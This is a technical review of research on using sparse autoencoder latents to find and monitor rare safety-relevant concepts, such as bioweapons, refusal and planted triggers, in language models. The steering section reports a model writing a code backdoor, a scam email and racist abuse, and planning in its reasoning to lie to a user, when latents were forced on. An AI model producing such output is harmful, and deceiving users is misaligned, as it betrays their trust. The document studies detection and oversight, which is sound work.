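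To test the labels, the team set some latents to chosen values. On every token, they split the activation into the dictionary's reconstruction and the remaining error, replaced one latent's value in the reconstruction, added the error back and let the model continue. They usually had to set a latent beyond its normal range to get interesting changes, but extreme values, such as 100 times the observed maximum, typically produced nonsense.

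| Latent | What the model did when the latent was forced on |
|---|---|
| Backdoors in code | Wrote a backdoor that opens a port and sends user input to it |
| Hatred and slurs | Alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it |
| Sycophantic praise | Lavishly praised a user who claimed to have invented a common saying |
| Secrecy | Planned, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
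| Scam emails | Wrote a scam email that it would ordinarily refuse to write |

Such results suggest that these latents respond to more than particular words. The backdoor latent also fired on pictures of hidden cameras and jewellery with a concealed USB drive, although the dictionary's training data contained no images.

The entries on biological weapons are the most encouraging evidence that a dictionary can learn rare concepts. At least seven latents from the 34M dictionary concern biological weapons or engineered viruses, a subject that is rare in ordinary text. Two of them have nearly identical labels about modifying viruses to make them more transmissible or dangerous. However, we don't know whether these latents fire on technical instructions. The published examples for one of them are general remarks, such as that biological agents can be hard to detect. This latent is called "Developing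 biological weapons" in the main text and "Discussion of the threat of biological weapons" in the appendix. People would expect a monitor using this latent to flag very different text depending on which label they read, since a newspaper article can fit only the second.

A latent labelled "Treacherous turns" has a similar problem. AI safety researchers use this phrase for an AI that behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop doing so. The published examples are about companies that change their behaviour after an acquisition or dominating a market, prosecutors who break their word, and a woman who might abandon someone. The latent may well represent betrayal in general and also fire on an AI that betrays its users. But the examples don't include such a case, so a reader who relies on the label is assuming that the latent generalizes to the rare case that matters for safety.

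Templeton and colleagues say their work does not show that any of the latents they catalogued are useful for safety, and that the more interesting question is when the latents activate. A latent's existence doesn't show that the model acts on it, and artificially activating the hatred latent makes the model do something it was trained to resist. When they asked the model questions about itself, they found active latents related to destructive AI and consciousness, but a latent for harmful AI might activate because the model is explaining that it was trained to be harmless.

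The catalogue contains only successful searches, so we can't use it to estimate how often a search for a rare concept fails. The informal comparison of the 1M and 34M lists also suggested that its labels are specific to each dictionary.

### Larger sets of harmful and harmless prompts

Later studies used thousands of prompts instead of a handful. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) compared how the latents in a 12,288-latent dictionary activated on 11,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless. It kept 25 latents that were more active on average on the harmful prompts and 50 that were more active on average on the harmless ones. A language model then labelled each latent by contrasting it with similar ones, but some latents had firing patterns that no single description fitted. *SAFER* (2025) applied a similar contrast to a reward model, which scores responses during training.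 It selected the latents whose activation differed most between preferred and rejected responses, had GPT-4o rate their relevance to safety, and kept those with the highest rating.

Larger prompt sets make coincidences less likely, but ranking latents by average activation is biased against rare concepts. Suppose six of the 5,500 harmful prompts concern pathogen modification, and a latent fires only on those six, at strength 10. Its average activation is about 0.011 higher on the harmful prompts than on the harmless ones. A mediocre latent that fires at strength 1 on half of the harmful prompts and a quarter of the harmless ones has a difference of 0.25, about 23 times as large. To find the rare concept, an analyst has to compare those six prompts with closely matched harmless ones.

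Contrast does work for some broader categories. *NExT-Guard* (2026) scored latents by how well they separate safe from unsafe text, then tested them as detectors of violence, sexual content, privacy violations and criminal planning. Latents with higher scores tended to have better precision and recall. This supports the search method, but these categories are far more common than the concepts that worry biosecurity researchers.

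*ActivationReasoning* (2025) had much worse results with a simpler selection method. It used about 3,700 examples to pick the most strongly activating latent for each of 14 categories of harm, then tested those latents on 3,000 others. Overall they scored 57.9, compared with about 50 for random guessing. The latent for self-harm scored 73.6, but those for terrorism and misinformation scored only 52.2 and 50.7. The paper takes the weakest scores as evidence that the dictionary has no latent closely aligned with those categories. The selection method could also explain them, because the strongest latent on a text is often one for syntax or another general property. A low score for one latent doesn't show that the dictionary lacks a better one, or a group of narrower latents that together cover the category.

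### What steering says about a label

Steering seems well suited to testing labels for rare concepts, because an analyst with no examples of a concept can still turn on its supposed latent and see what the model writes. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested how well labels predict the effects of steering, using 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology from the 34M dictionary.

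The researchers steered each latent with factors from −20 to 20. They measured social bias with BBQ, a question-answering benchmark that covers nine kinds of bias, and political leanings with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. They used two other benchmarks to check whether the model still answered knowledge questions correctly. For all 29 latents, factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on accuracy, while stronger steering reduced it sharply.

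At factors between −5 and 5, some effects matched the labels. Raising a latent for anti-abortion views increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and raising one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47. Two latents, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, reduced bias scores in all nine categories. At a factor of 5, the latent for multiple perspectives lowered the age-bias score by 17 per cent, apparently without reducing accuracy on BBQ.

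Other effects would have been hard to guess. Raising the factor from −5 to 5 on a latent labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased the gender-bias score by 10 per cent and the age-bias score by 13 per cent, although the latent doesn't necessarily fire on text about age. The anti-abortion latent raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while a latent specifically about immigration raised it by only 3.9.

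The "awareness" label correctly describes text about gender disparities, but it doesn't indicate whether the latent makes the model avoid a stereotype or repeat it. *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024) shows that the unsteered model completed a sentence about a nurse sometimes with "she" and sometimes with "he". When Templeton and colleagues forced the same latent on in earlier experiments, Claude favoured female pronouns and discussed how women had historically dominated the profession.

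Anthropic explains that the labels describe the contexts in which latents fire, which need not match the latents' effects. An unexpected effect therefore doesn't prove that a label is wrong. The anti-abortion latent could detect anti-abortion text very well and still influence answers on immigration, perhaps because views on the two issues often occur together. An accurate description of when a latent fires is enough for monitoring, but switching off a dangerous behaviour also requires knowing what else the latent affects.

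The study may exaggerate the side effects of steering because the researchers steered the model both while it read the question and while it answered, and they estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. In preliminary tests, changing the prompt had side effects comparable to those of steering. But social bias is an easy case to check because benchmarks for it already exist. A developer who finds a latent for an unusual laboratory technique would first have to build a test of what the latent does.

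### Later evidence on steering

Like *Evaluating feature steering*, *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found side effects. When it strengthened refusal in the small model Phi-3 Mini, the model also refused more safe requests. The model's scores on tests of factual recall and reasoning fell as well, even though it never refused a question on those tests.

One possible reason is that a behaviour such as refusal has no single latent. In *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, Yeon, Cinus and colleagues argue that refusal and harmful compliance seem to depend on structure distributed across the activations. Their method encourages decoder directions to reflect which neurons tend to be active together. It then steers with a group of directions, which they report makes refusal more selective. There is also evidence that groups of latents help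 in fine-tuning. *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) confines training updates to a small space built from safety-related directions. It reports a safety rate of up to 99.6 per cent on Gemma 2 9B, 7.4 points higher than fine-tuning the whole model.

Choosing and labelling latents better also improves steering. AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, had found that sparse autoencoders steer models worse than simple alternatives. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) chose and labelled latents using texts whose subjects were already known, instead of using explanations generated by a language model. Sparse autoencoders then did almost as well on AxBench as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute, but still worse than prompting. Some of the earlier poor results may therefore be due more to bad selection or labelling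 than to bad latents.

Their procedure treats a latent as detecting a subject if it fires on more than a certain share of a text's tokens. It then scores the match with a version of F1, a measure that combines precision and recall:

score = 2TP / (2TP + w·FP + FN)

TP is the number of correct detections, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of misses. The weight w adjusts for how common the subject is in the labelled texts. Suppose 10 of 1,000 texts concern a rare subject, and a latent fires on all 10 and on 99 of the others. The ordinary F1 score, with w = 1, is 0.17. If the weight is set as though half the texts concerned the subject, w is about 0.01 and the score rises to 0.95. The weighted score is reasonable for finding the latent that best matches a subject, but it would overstate the latent's value as a monitor, since about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

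Jørgensen and Hansen test whether a latent fires on a minimum share of a text's tokens, trying thresholds from 5 to 95 per cent. This suits topics that run through a whole text, such as baseball. But a latent for a three-token trigger phrase in a 100-token text would fall below even the lowest threshold, so the procedure would record it as missing the phrase even if it fired on all three tokens. Using the latent's maximum activation over the text would avoid this, but the analyst would still need labelled texts containing the phrase.

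## Adding examples of the rare concept to the training data

Whether a dictionary learns a latent for a concept depends largely on how often the concept occurs in the dictionary's training data, which researchers choose. They can make a rare concept common by adding text about it, a technique called oversampling. This takes much less compute than training a dictionary with a billion latents.

### The bioweapons note

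In September 2024, Anthropic published a short note about a search for latents specific to biological weapons in Claude 3 Sonnet. Even the dictionary with 34 million latents had few. The most relevant biology latents responded to resources for making dangerous or illegal things in general, including bombs and recreational drugs. The team then mixed synthetic text about biological weapons into the dictionary's training data. Afterward, the most important latent for predicting harmful biology prompts responded to text about modifying pathogens, and another important one responded to text about dispersing viral particles.

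Claude 3 Sonnet stayed the same, so it must already have represented these subjects in enough detail for a dictionary to separate them. The result also suggests that coverage depends at least partly on the dictionary's training data and not only on the model's, a question that the study of chemical elements and cities left open.

The note describes preliminary work and gives few measurements. It doesn't report how much of the mixture was synthetic, how many new latents appeared or how many harmful prompts those latents missed. It also doesn't report a control run retrained on the original mixture, which would have shown how much of the change came from the added text. Paulo and Belrose found that retraining alone can change many latents. The new latents are the kind the team predicted, so I doubt chance explains them, but the size of the effect is unknown.

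It is also unclear how the note fits with the earlier catalogue of safety-relevant latents, which includes several about biological weapons from the same dictionary. Perhaps those earlier latents respond mainly to general discussion of the threat and were therefore poor predictors of harmful prompts. If the synthetic texts share a style, the new latents may have learned some of it along with the subject, and might then miss the same content in a real laboratory protocol.

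### How little text is needed

A short calculation shows why a small addition can have a large effect. Let p be the concept's frequency in the ordinary training data, q its frequency in the added text, and s the share of the new mixture that the added text makes up. The concept's new frequency is

p′ = (1 − s)p + sq

Suppose the concept occurs once per billion tokens in ordinary data. The threshold frequency for the 34M dictionary, at which a concept has an even chance of having a latent, was about one in 12 million tokens, so this concept is more than 80 times too rare. If the added text contains the concept once per thousand tokens, it needs to make up only about 0.008 per cent of the mixture to bring the concept to the threshold. In a training run of 10 billion tokens, this is about 820,000 tokens, or several books.

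Adding 10 million tokens of text, or 0.1 per cent of the mixture, raises the concept's frequency to about one in a million, which is 12 times the threshold. It also raises the number of examples from about ten to about 10,000, so the dictionary has much more to learn from. The frequency of everything else falls by only 0.1 per cent.

Details within the subject have to pass the same threshold. When the added text is 0.1 per cent of the mixture, a detail must occur on about one in 12,000 of the added tokens. At 10 per cent, about one in 1.2 million would be enough, but the developer would need a billion tokens of text on the subject. A developer with only 10 million tokens could repeat them a hundred times, which would make each detail more frequent without adding any new examples of it.

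These figures assume that the threshold depends only on the dictionary's training data, and that the concept is as easy to learn as a chemical element or a city. A rare variant of a common concept would probably need more text, because a latent for the common concept may already reconstruct most of the variant's activation.

### Three designs for a single subject

In 2024, Jacob Drori compared three alternatives to mixing extra text into the general data, using Google's small model Gemma 2B. Drori started with a general dictionary trained on web text, with 16 latents for every dimension of the activation. The extra text came from collections of textbooks on subjects such as high-school biology and college mathematics, each containing between 1 million and 10 million tokens.

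The simplest design is to fine-tune the general dictionary by continuing its training on the textbooks. Another is to train a small new dictionary on the textbooks alone. The third, a form of boosting, is to keep the general dictionary fixed, train a small dictionary on the general dictionary's reconstruction error (the residual), and add the two reconstructions together. Both kinds of small dictionary had two latents per dimension.

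| | Fine-tuned general dictionary | Small dictionary, subject alone | Small dictionary, residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction on the subject | slightly better | slightly better | slightly worse |
| Rarity of latents in web text | same as the general dictionary | less rare than the residual design | rarest |
| Novelty compared with the general dictionary | almost none | lower than the residual design | highest |
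| Blind rating of how specific latents are to the subject | not rated | lower | higher |

To test reconstruction, Drori replaced the model's activations with reconstructions and measured how well the model still predicted the text. To test novelty, Drori compared each latent's weights with those of the most similar latent in the general dictionary. The fine-tuned latents matched very closely, especially in their encoder weights, and fired most strongly on the same texts as before. Fine-tuning apparently improved reconstruction by slightly adjusting all the existing latents, without creating new ones.

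Drori and a colleague took 100 random latents from each of the two small dictionaries for college mathematics. They explained each latent using the examples that activated it most strongly, then scored how specific the explanation was to mathematics, without knowing which dictionary the latent came from. The residual latents tended to score higher, and results were similar for biology textbooks. The residual latents included one for the base case of a proof by induction and one for associativity. The associativity latent never fired on the web text, so it would have counted as dead in a test on ordinary data.

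The better the general dictionary has learned the common concepts, the more the residual design favours rarer ones. Suppose a grammatical feature occurs on a tenth of textbook tokens and a mathematical one on a thousandth, both with a strength of 1. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a latent for the grammatical feature lowers the average loss by 0.1, and one for the mathematical feature lowers it by 0.001. If the general dictionary leaves only 0.5 per cent of the grammatical feature's squared length in the residual, a latent for what remains lowers the loss by just 0.0005, so the mathematical feature takes priority. But if it leaves 5 per cent, that latent lowers the loss by 0.005, and the small dictionary will use latents to correct the general dictionary's mistakes.

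Training only on text about the subject can also make the dictionary less useful for monitoring. If almost every token carries a feature for virology, training can store that feature in the decoder's fixed offset, b, which has no sparsity penalty. The dictionary may then have latents for many details of virology but none that separates virology from other subjects. Adding ordinary text to the training data avoids this.

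Drori tested one model on a few school and college subjects and did not compare these designs with Anthropic's. The results are still a good reason not to choose a design by reconstruction alone, since fine-tuning did well on that measure but found essentially nothing new.

### Finding more text from a few examples

A developer may have only a handful of examples of the concept. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) search a large general corpus for texts similar to a small seed set, then fine-tune a general dictionary on what they find. They call the result a "specialized sparse autoencoder". Drori uses the same name for the residual design, so results for one don't necessarily apply to the other.

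They tried three ways of choosing texts. The first, BM25, ranks texts by the words they share with the seeds and gives more weight to unusual words. The second uses a model that turns each text into a vector and selects the texts whose vectors are most similar to those of the seeds. The third, TracIn, scores a candidate text z against the seeds z′ by

score = ∇L(z) · ∇L(z′)

where ∇L is the gradient of the dictionary's loss with respect to its weights. A high score means that a small training step on the candidate should also lower the loss on the seeds. Computing gradients for a whole corpus is expensive, so the researchers first reduced it to 1 per cent with one of the other methods.

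In the main experiment, the researchers used 9,200 tokens of physics papers as seeds to retrieve 13.9 million tokens of web text. They fine-tuned a dictionary of 16,384 latents for Gemma 2B on this text and tested it on other physics papers and on physics questions and answers. For retrieval, TracIn worked slightly better than vector similarity, which worked better than BM25. Fine-tuning on the whole corpus did worst on the physics papers. An experiment on toxic text, with about 4,000 tokens of seeds, gave similar results.

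BM25 did reasonably well on the physics papers but much worse on the questions and answers, so matching words seems to have selected text too similar in form to the seeds. Training repeatedly on the seeds had the same drawback, improving results on papers but worsening them on questions. These results are a reason to test a dictionary for a dangerous subject on a kind of text that the seeds don't include, such as chat messages if the seeds are research papers.

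Muhamed and colleagues tested whether a dictionary represented rarer concepts by listing the ten tokens that each latent's direction most strongly promotes in the model's output. They counted how many of the tokens in physics papers appeared on at least one list. The dictionary fine-tuned on retrieved text covered more of the rare tokens, many of them physics terms, than the one fine-tuned on the whole corpus. Changing the training loss increased the coverage further, as the next section describes.

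This need not contradict Drori's finding that fine-tuning creates almost no new latents, because the two experiments measured different things. A latent's direction can shift enough to promote a few new physics terms while its encoder weights, which determine when it fires, hardly change. Muhamed and colleagues also found that many latents fired about as often after fine-tuning on retrieved text as after fine-tuning on the whole corpus. So fine-tuning may have made existing latents more relevant to physics without producing a separate latent for each rare concept. A monitor depends on whether a latent fires on the concept, which the lists of promoted tokens don't measure.

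### Removing gender from a job classifier

Muhamed and colleagues also tested whether fine-tuned dictionaries are more useful in practice. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses in Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, using the activations of a small model, Pythia 70M. All the professors in the classifier's training data were men and all the nurses were women, so it could succeed by detecting gender. On a balanced test set, its accuracy was only 24.4 per cent for the worst of the four combinations of gender and profession.

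The researchers then switched off the latents most responsible for the classifier's use of gender. They did this once with general dictionaries and once with dictionaries fine-tuned on 8 million tokens they had retrieved using five biographies as seeds. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the original biased data with the gender latents still switched off.

| Accuracy for the worst group | General dictionaries | Fine-tuned dictionaries |
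|---|---|---|
| All latents kept | 76.0% | 88.5% |
| All latents kept, classifier retrained | 89.0% | 89.5% |
| One-eighth of latents kept | 48.6% | 78.8% |
| One-eighth of latents kept, classifier retrained | 57.1% | 88.5% |

The paper's abstract reports the gain of 12.5 percentage points shown in the first row. After retraining, the difference is only half a point, so the special dictionaries would be of little benefit to anyone able to retrain the classifier. A classifier trained on balanced data scored 91.9 per cent, which left little room for improvement.

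The last two rows are more relevant to rare concepts. For these, the researchers cut the general dictionaries to their first 4,096 latents and fine-tuned the smaller versions on the retrieved text. Even after retraining, the fine-tuned versions were ahead by more than 31 points. This suggests that well-chosen data helps most when the general dictionary lacks latents for the task, as we would expect it to for a rare concept. But removing seven-eighths of the latents from a finished dictionary only crudely approximates a dictionary that never learned them.

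The experiment shows that fine-tuning can change when latents fire. At one activation threshold, the fine-tuned dictionaries had 908 active latents, compared with 602 for the general ones. The experiment does not show that fine-tuning helps an analyst discover an unknown problem, because gender is a common concept and the researchers used labels from the balanced data to choose which latents to switch off.

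### Refusal and the choice of dataset

A concept can be important to a chatbot's behavior and still be rare in the text used to train its dictionary. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) studied a direction that controls whether a small chat model, Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, refuses a request. They computed this refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation at the end of harmless instructions from its average at the end of harmful ones.

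They trained two dictionaries of 32,768 latents on the model, using identical settings and 400 million tokens for each. One used the Pile, a collection that includes web text, and the other used a million real conversations with chatbots. Each dictionary explained about 81 per cent of the variance on its own kind of data and 74 to 75 per cent on the other kind.

The two dictionaries differed much more on refusal than this gap of six or seven points suggests. The chat dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction more accurately, and the Pile dictionary needed more than 32 latents to match the direction better than the chat dictionary did with one. In the chat dictionary, the most important latents fired at the end of harmful or harmless requests. One of the most important latents in the Pile dictionary often fired on line breaks in chemistry text.

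The Pile dictionary lacks the latent a monitor needs, one that fires on harmful instructions. Its closest match to the refusal direction fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". Kissane and colleagues suggest that harmful text is common enough in the Pile for the dictionary to learn a latent for it, while harmful instructions are too rare.

The researchers also trained dictionaries on the base model, the version of Qwen before chat training. A dictionary trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the refusal direction better than one trained on the chat model with the Pile. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of model version, even for refusal, which we associate with chat training. However, they used one very small model and trained each dictionary only once, so they could not measure how much the results vary between seeds.

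Better data may not be enough to make a good monitor. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind fine-tuned dictionaries on chat data to detect harmful intent, but this closed only about half of their performance gap with linear probes. A later section covers that comparison and tests of bioweapons classifiers.

### Dictionaries for medicine and chemistry

Researchers have since trained larger dictionaries on single subjects. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) used about 50 million tokens of medical questions and answers to train dictionaries for two Gemma 2 models. The medical dictionaries explained about 15 to 20 per cent more variance than comparable Gemma Scope dictionaries. Their reconstruction error was also less predictable with a linear formula, which suggests they missed fewer of the features in medical text.

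The published examples include latents for infectious mononucleosis, fractures of the femur and hair cells in the ear. The Gemma Scope latents listed for comparison respond to less specific things, such as the words "often" and "get". These examples were selected, so they don't show how many medical concepts each dictionary covers. About 94 per cent of the training texts came from a single collection of entrance-exam questions, so some of the improvement may come from learning the form of exam questions. A latent for mononucleosis learned from those questions might fail on a doctor's notes.

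Koriagin, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting*, tested the residual design with far more data than Drori. For each subject, they trained 1,024 extra latents on a billion tokens. On a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, these raised the explained variance from 0.571 to 0.716 for chemistry and from 0.455 to 0.725 for Russian text, with almost no effect on general text. One of the new latents responded to the formation of supramolecular structures (assemblies of several molecules). The most similar latents in the general dictionary responded to protein databases, scientific measurements and mineralogy.

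They also fine-tuned the whole general dictionary on the same amount of data. For debates at the United Nations, the results were:

| Explained variance | General text | UN debates |
|---|---|---|
| General dictionary | 0.719 | 0.69 |
| With 1,024 residual latents | 0.719 | 0.774 |
| After fine-tuning every latent | 0.515 | 0.850 |

Koriagin and colleagues, like Drori, found that fine-tuning gave the best reconstruction on the chosen subject. But in their case it also made reconstruction of general text much worse, so the latents must have changed a great deal. Drori used at most a hundredth as much data, which may explain the difference. Fine-tuning may therefore produce few new latents when text is scarce and overwrite useful old ones when it is plentiful. The residual design avoids this overwriting by leaving the general dictionary unchanged.

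### When there is too little text

A billion tokens is unrealistic for most dangerous subjects. With fewer than 100 million tokens, the residual latents of Koriagin and colleagues could reduce the explained variance on general text by up to 31 per cent. Their small dictionary has no decoder offset, so it can affect a reconstruction only when one of its latents fires. The drop must come from latents firing on ordinary text and making its reconstruction worse, which could cause false alarms in a monitor.

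A small dataset also makes it less certain which latents will appear. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on different amounts of web text and compared each with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Dictionaries trained on 25 to 50 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as the reference, and those trained on 5 million did only modestly worse. The latents differed much more. In one set of dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, only 2 per cent of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million.

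The 29 per cent figure is less bad than it seems, because two dictionaries trained on the full amount with different seeds would not match completely either. A narrow subject also contains fewer concepts than the web, so it might need less text, but Drori's collections of textbooks had no more than 10 million tokens. There is evidence that such a small dictionary reconstructs its subject well, but we can't infer from this that another run would find the same latents.

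### Does the analyst have to know what to look for?

The main objection to all these methods is that someone has to choose the text, which seems to rule out finding concepts nobody thought to look for. If a developer already has thousands of examples of a danger, training a classifier on them may be simpler than training a dictionary.

However, choosing a subject is much easier than listing everything dangerous within it. Drori's dictionaries learned associativity and the base case of an induction because the textbooks contained them, although nobody had specified either concept. Similarly, a developer could train a dictionary on virology papers and find a latent for a technique that only a specialist would have thought to list. A classifier trained to recognise virology would only detect whether a text was about virology and would not reveal the technique.

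I find this reply convincing when the text contains the unknown detail often enough. Ordinary textbooks and papers are better for this than text written for the training set. In the bioweapons experiment, the synthetic text presumably already covered pathogen modification and dispersal, so the latents learned for them are weaker evidence that the method can reveal something its users had not considered.

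*Qwen-Scope* (2026) suggests that text written about a broad theme may not cover all its details. The experiment measured what share of a list of safety-related latents different sets of text activated. Text sampled from an existing safety corpus covered the rarer latents only slowly, and synthetic text on general safety themes still left a substantial portion uncovered. Text written for specific latents covered 99.74 per cent with the same budget. The text was meant for training the language model, and the method starts from existing latents, so it can't supply a latent that a dictionary lacks. But the gaps in the general synthetic text suggest that a developer who only asks for varied examples of harm may miss many of its rarer forms.

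Retrieval has a similar limit. Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the seed texts. A search for texts similar to known examples will tend to find familiar versions of the problem, and it can't find examples of a concept that is absent from the corpus.

Choosing data without naming any subject might avoid these limits. Ghosh and colleagues tried farthest-point sampling, which repeatedly selects the activation farthest from those already chosen, so unusual activations make up more of the training data. Language models described the resulting latents better than latents from random samples in 79 per cent of matched comparisons, but reconstruction was worse. The method favoured large-magnitude activations, which may be unusual for reasons unrelated to rare concepts. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test whether it found more rare concepts.

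A developer who suspects a planted trigger phrase but doesn't know what it is could choose data by its source. Suppose someone may have tampered with 10 million tokens of the model's fine-tuning data, and the developer adds all of them to a dictionary's training mixture of 10 billion tokens. If the phrase has three tokens and appears in 1,000 examples, it makes up 3,000 tokens of the mixture, or about one in 3.3 million. That frequency is above the threshold for the 34M dictionary. The analyst would still have to recognise the phrase's latent among millions of others, and an outside investigator would usually not have the fine-tuning data.

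Other dangers have no obvious source of text to add. A developer who wanted to oversample a model's own lies to its users, and not just text about deception, would need recordings of the model lying and some way to know that it was lying.

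## Changing the training method to favour rare concepts

A developer who has no extra text about a rare concept can try to learn more from the few examples already in the data. Ordinary training makes poor use of these examples, both because they hardly affect the average loss and because a latent that seldom fires gets few useful updates. Researchers have experimented with losses that are not plain averages, update rules that help rarely active latents learn faster, and ways to keep latents from dying.

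### Giving more weight to badly reconstructed tokens

Muhamed and colleagues combined their retrieval method with tilted empirical risk minimization, which replaces the average loss with a "tilted" one. For a batch of N tokens with losses L₁, L₂ and so on, it is

tilted loss = (1/t) log [ (1/N) Σ exp(t Lᵢ) ]

The number t is the tilt. When t is close to 0, the formula gives the ordinary average, and as t grows, it approaches the largest loss in the batch. The gradient used for each update weights token *i* by exp(tLᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(tLⱼ) over the whole batch.

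Suppose 999 tokens have a loss of 1, and one token with a rare concept has a loss of 5.

| Tilt t | Tilted loss | Weight of the rare token |
|---|---|---|
| near 0 | 1.004 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 2 | 1.69 | 75% |
| 3 | 2.70 | 99% |
| very large | 5 | 100% |

The weight depends on how badly the dictionary reconstructs a token, not on how rare the concept is. If a general virology latent already accounts for most of the activation on a token in text about pathogen modification, the loss on that token might be 2 instead of 5. Its weight at t = 2 would then be only 0.7 per cent. Tilting therefore does less for rare variants of common concepts, which probably include many dangerous concepts.

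Tilting also can't create examples. A concept that occurs on one token in a million appears in about one in 244 batches of 4,096 tokens, the batch size used in the main experiments. A high tilt can make the concept dominate that batch, but the other 243 contain no examples to learn from. This is a good reason to combine tilting with retrieval, as Muhamed and colleagues did.

### Experiments with the tilted loss

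Muhamed and colleagues first tested the loss on TinyStories-1M, a language model with a million parameters. They trained one dictionary of 64 latents with the ordinary loss and another with a tilt of 10⁹, which in practice means training on the worst-reconstructed token in each batch. The tilted dictionary had a slightly higher average error but a lower maximum error. Its error on rare tokens was also lower and less variable.

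The tilted latents pointed in more varied directions. It took 40 principal components (perpendicular axes) to account for the variation among them, compared with 21 for the ordinary dictionary. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated how varied each latent's examples were, the tilted dictionary had more latents at both extremes, some specific to rare concepts and others covering a wide range of common and rare ones.

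This is encouraging, but about 16 of the 64 latents were active at once. A dictionary with millions of latents and a few hundred active at once could behave very differently.

For Gemma 2B, the researchers fine-tuned a general dictionary on the physics and toxic text they had retrieved, with tilts of 500 and 10⁹. They again measured coverage by the tokens that latents most strongly promote in the model's output. Tilting increased the share of covered tokens that were rare. On toxic text, the two tilts gave the same curve. This is expected because at a tilt of 500, a token whose loss is 0.02 higher than another's already gets about 22,000 times as much weight.

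However, the researchers scaled each dictionary's curve so that its total coverage equalled 1. The curves therefore show how coverage is divided between common and rare tokens, not how many rare tokens each dictionary covers. A dictionary could look better on this measure just by covering fewer common tokens.

The researchers also tested whether tilting made latents easier to explain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an explanation of each latent from its ten strongest examples, then used it to predict which of ten new texts would activate the latent. Explanations of tilted latents led to better predictions than explanations of latents fine-tuned with the ordinary loss, which did no better than the baseline.

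Muhamed and colleagues attribute this to tilted latents being coarser, so it may be weak evidence about rare concepts. The published explanations for a tilt of 500 cover four latents, which respond to the digit zero in citations, mathematical notation and two kinds of punctuation. Four latents are too few to judge the whole dictionary, but one that responds to commas is easy to explain and doesn't help find rare concepts.

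The paper's appendix also gives a formal argument that tilting makes latents more interpretable, based on data with one large cluster and one small one. The argument assumes that tilting makes the small cluster's code much sparser while hardly affecting the large cluster's, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

### Costs, and the problem of noise

The researchers say tilting trades precision for recall. Broader latents should miss fewer cases, but they give a monitor more false alarms. Tilting also takes more compute, and high tilts can make training slow or numerically unstable. The fine-tuned dictionaries preserved the model's predictions about as well as untilted ones only within a limited range of sparsity. Outside that range, the average loss could rise or many latents could become inactive.

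A more basic difficulty is that rare concepts are only one cause of high error. If one of the 999 ordinary tokens in the example above came from garbled text and had a loss of 6, it would get 85 per cent of the weight at t = 2, and the rare concept would get only 11 per cent. At t = 500 or more, the rare concept would get almost none.

Long activation vectors could have the same effect. If the dictionary fails to reconstruct the same fraction of two vectors, and one is three times as long as the other, the longer one has nine times the squared error. The farthest-point sampling that Ghosh and colleagues tried had a similar bias.

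Engels and colleagues found that part of the error barely shrinks as dictionaries grow, so some of the worst errors would probably remain even if training concentrated on them. Training with a high tilt could keep adjusting latents to fix errors that no set of latents can fix, making the reconstruction of everything else worse.

A tilted loss gives more weight to badly reconstructed tokens, which can be irrelevant to the concepts a developer wants to find. A moderate tilt limits this problem. So does training only on text about the chosen subject, where a badly reconstructed token is more likely to be relevant. A developer could also read the tokens that receive the most weight. If most come from broken web pages, the tilted loss is not helping to find rare concepts.

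### Learning rare directions faster

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, keep an average loss but change how training reduces it. Their method, BeFOND, has no encoder. It treats each feature as present or absent, and for every activation x it repeatedly revises an estimate rᵢ of the probability that feature *i* is present. In the simplest case, the evidence for feature *i* is

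dᵢ · x − ½‖dᵢ‖² − Σ (dᵢ · dⱼ) rⱼ, summed over all j ≠ i

The first term measures how well the activation matches the latent's direction. The sum subtracts the part of that match that other features probably caused. For example, text about vaccine research may partly match a direction for pathogen modification because both overlap with virology. Once the estimate for virology is high, the evidence for pathogen modification falls.

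Statisticians call this "explaining away". The paper illustrates it with a wet lawn, which could have been caused by either rain or a sprinkler. In one version, the correct probability that the sprinkler was on is 29 per cent when the roof provides no evidence, and 3 per cent when the roof is wet. BeFOND's estimate falls from 23 to 2 per cent. The researchers also fitted encoders that, like most sparse autoencoders, use a single projection for each latent. The best one's estimate falls only from 14 to 6 per cent. They also prove that no such encoder can always give the exact probability for a feature whose direction partly overlaps with another's.

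BeFOND's other change concerns how training updates the directions. With ordinary gradient descent, a latent's average update is proportional to p, the frequency of its concept. Under simplifying assumptions, the error in its direction after training time τ shrinks by a factor of

e^(−ηpτ)

where η is the learning rate. A concept a thousand times rarer than another therefore takes a thousand times as long to learn equally well. Adam, the standard optimizer for sparse autoencoders, partly corrects for this. In a simplified analysis by Vafaii and colleagues, the slowest direction still takes at least the square root of that ratio, or about 32 times as long.

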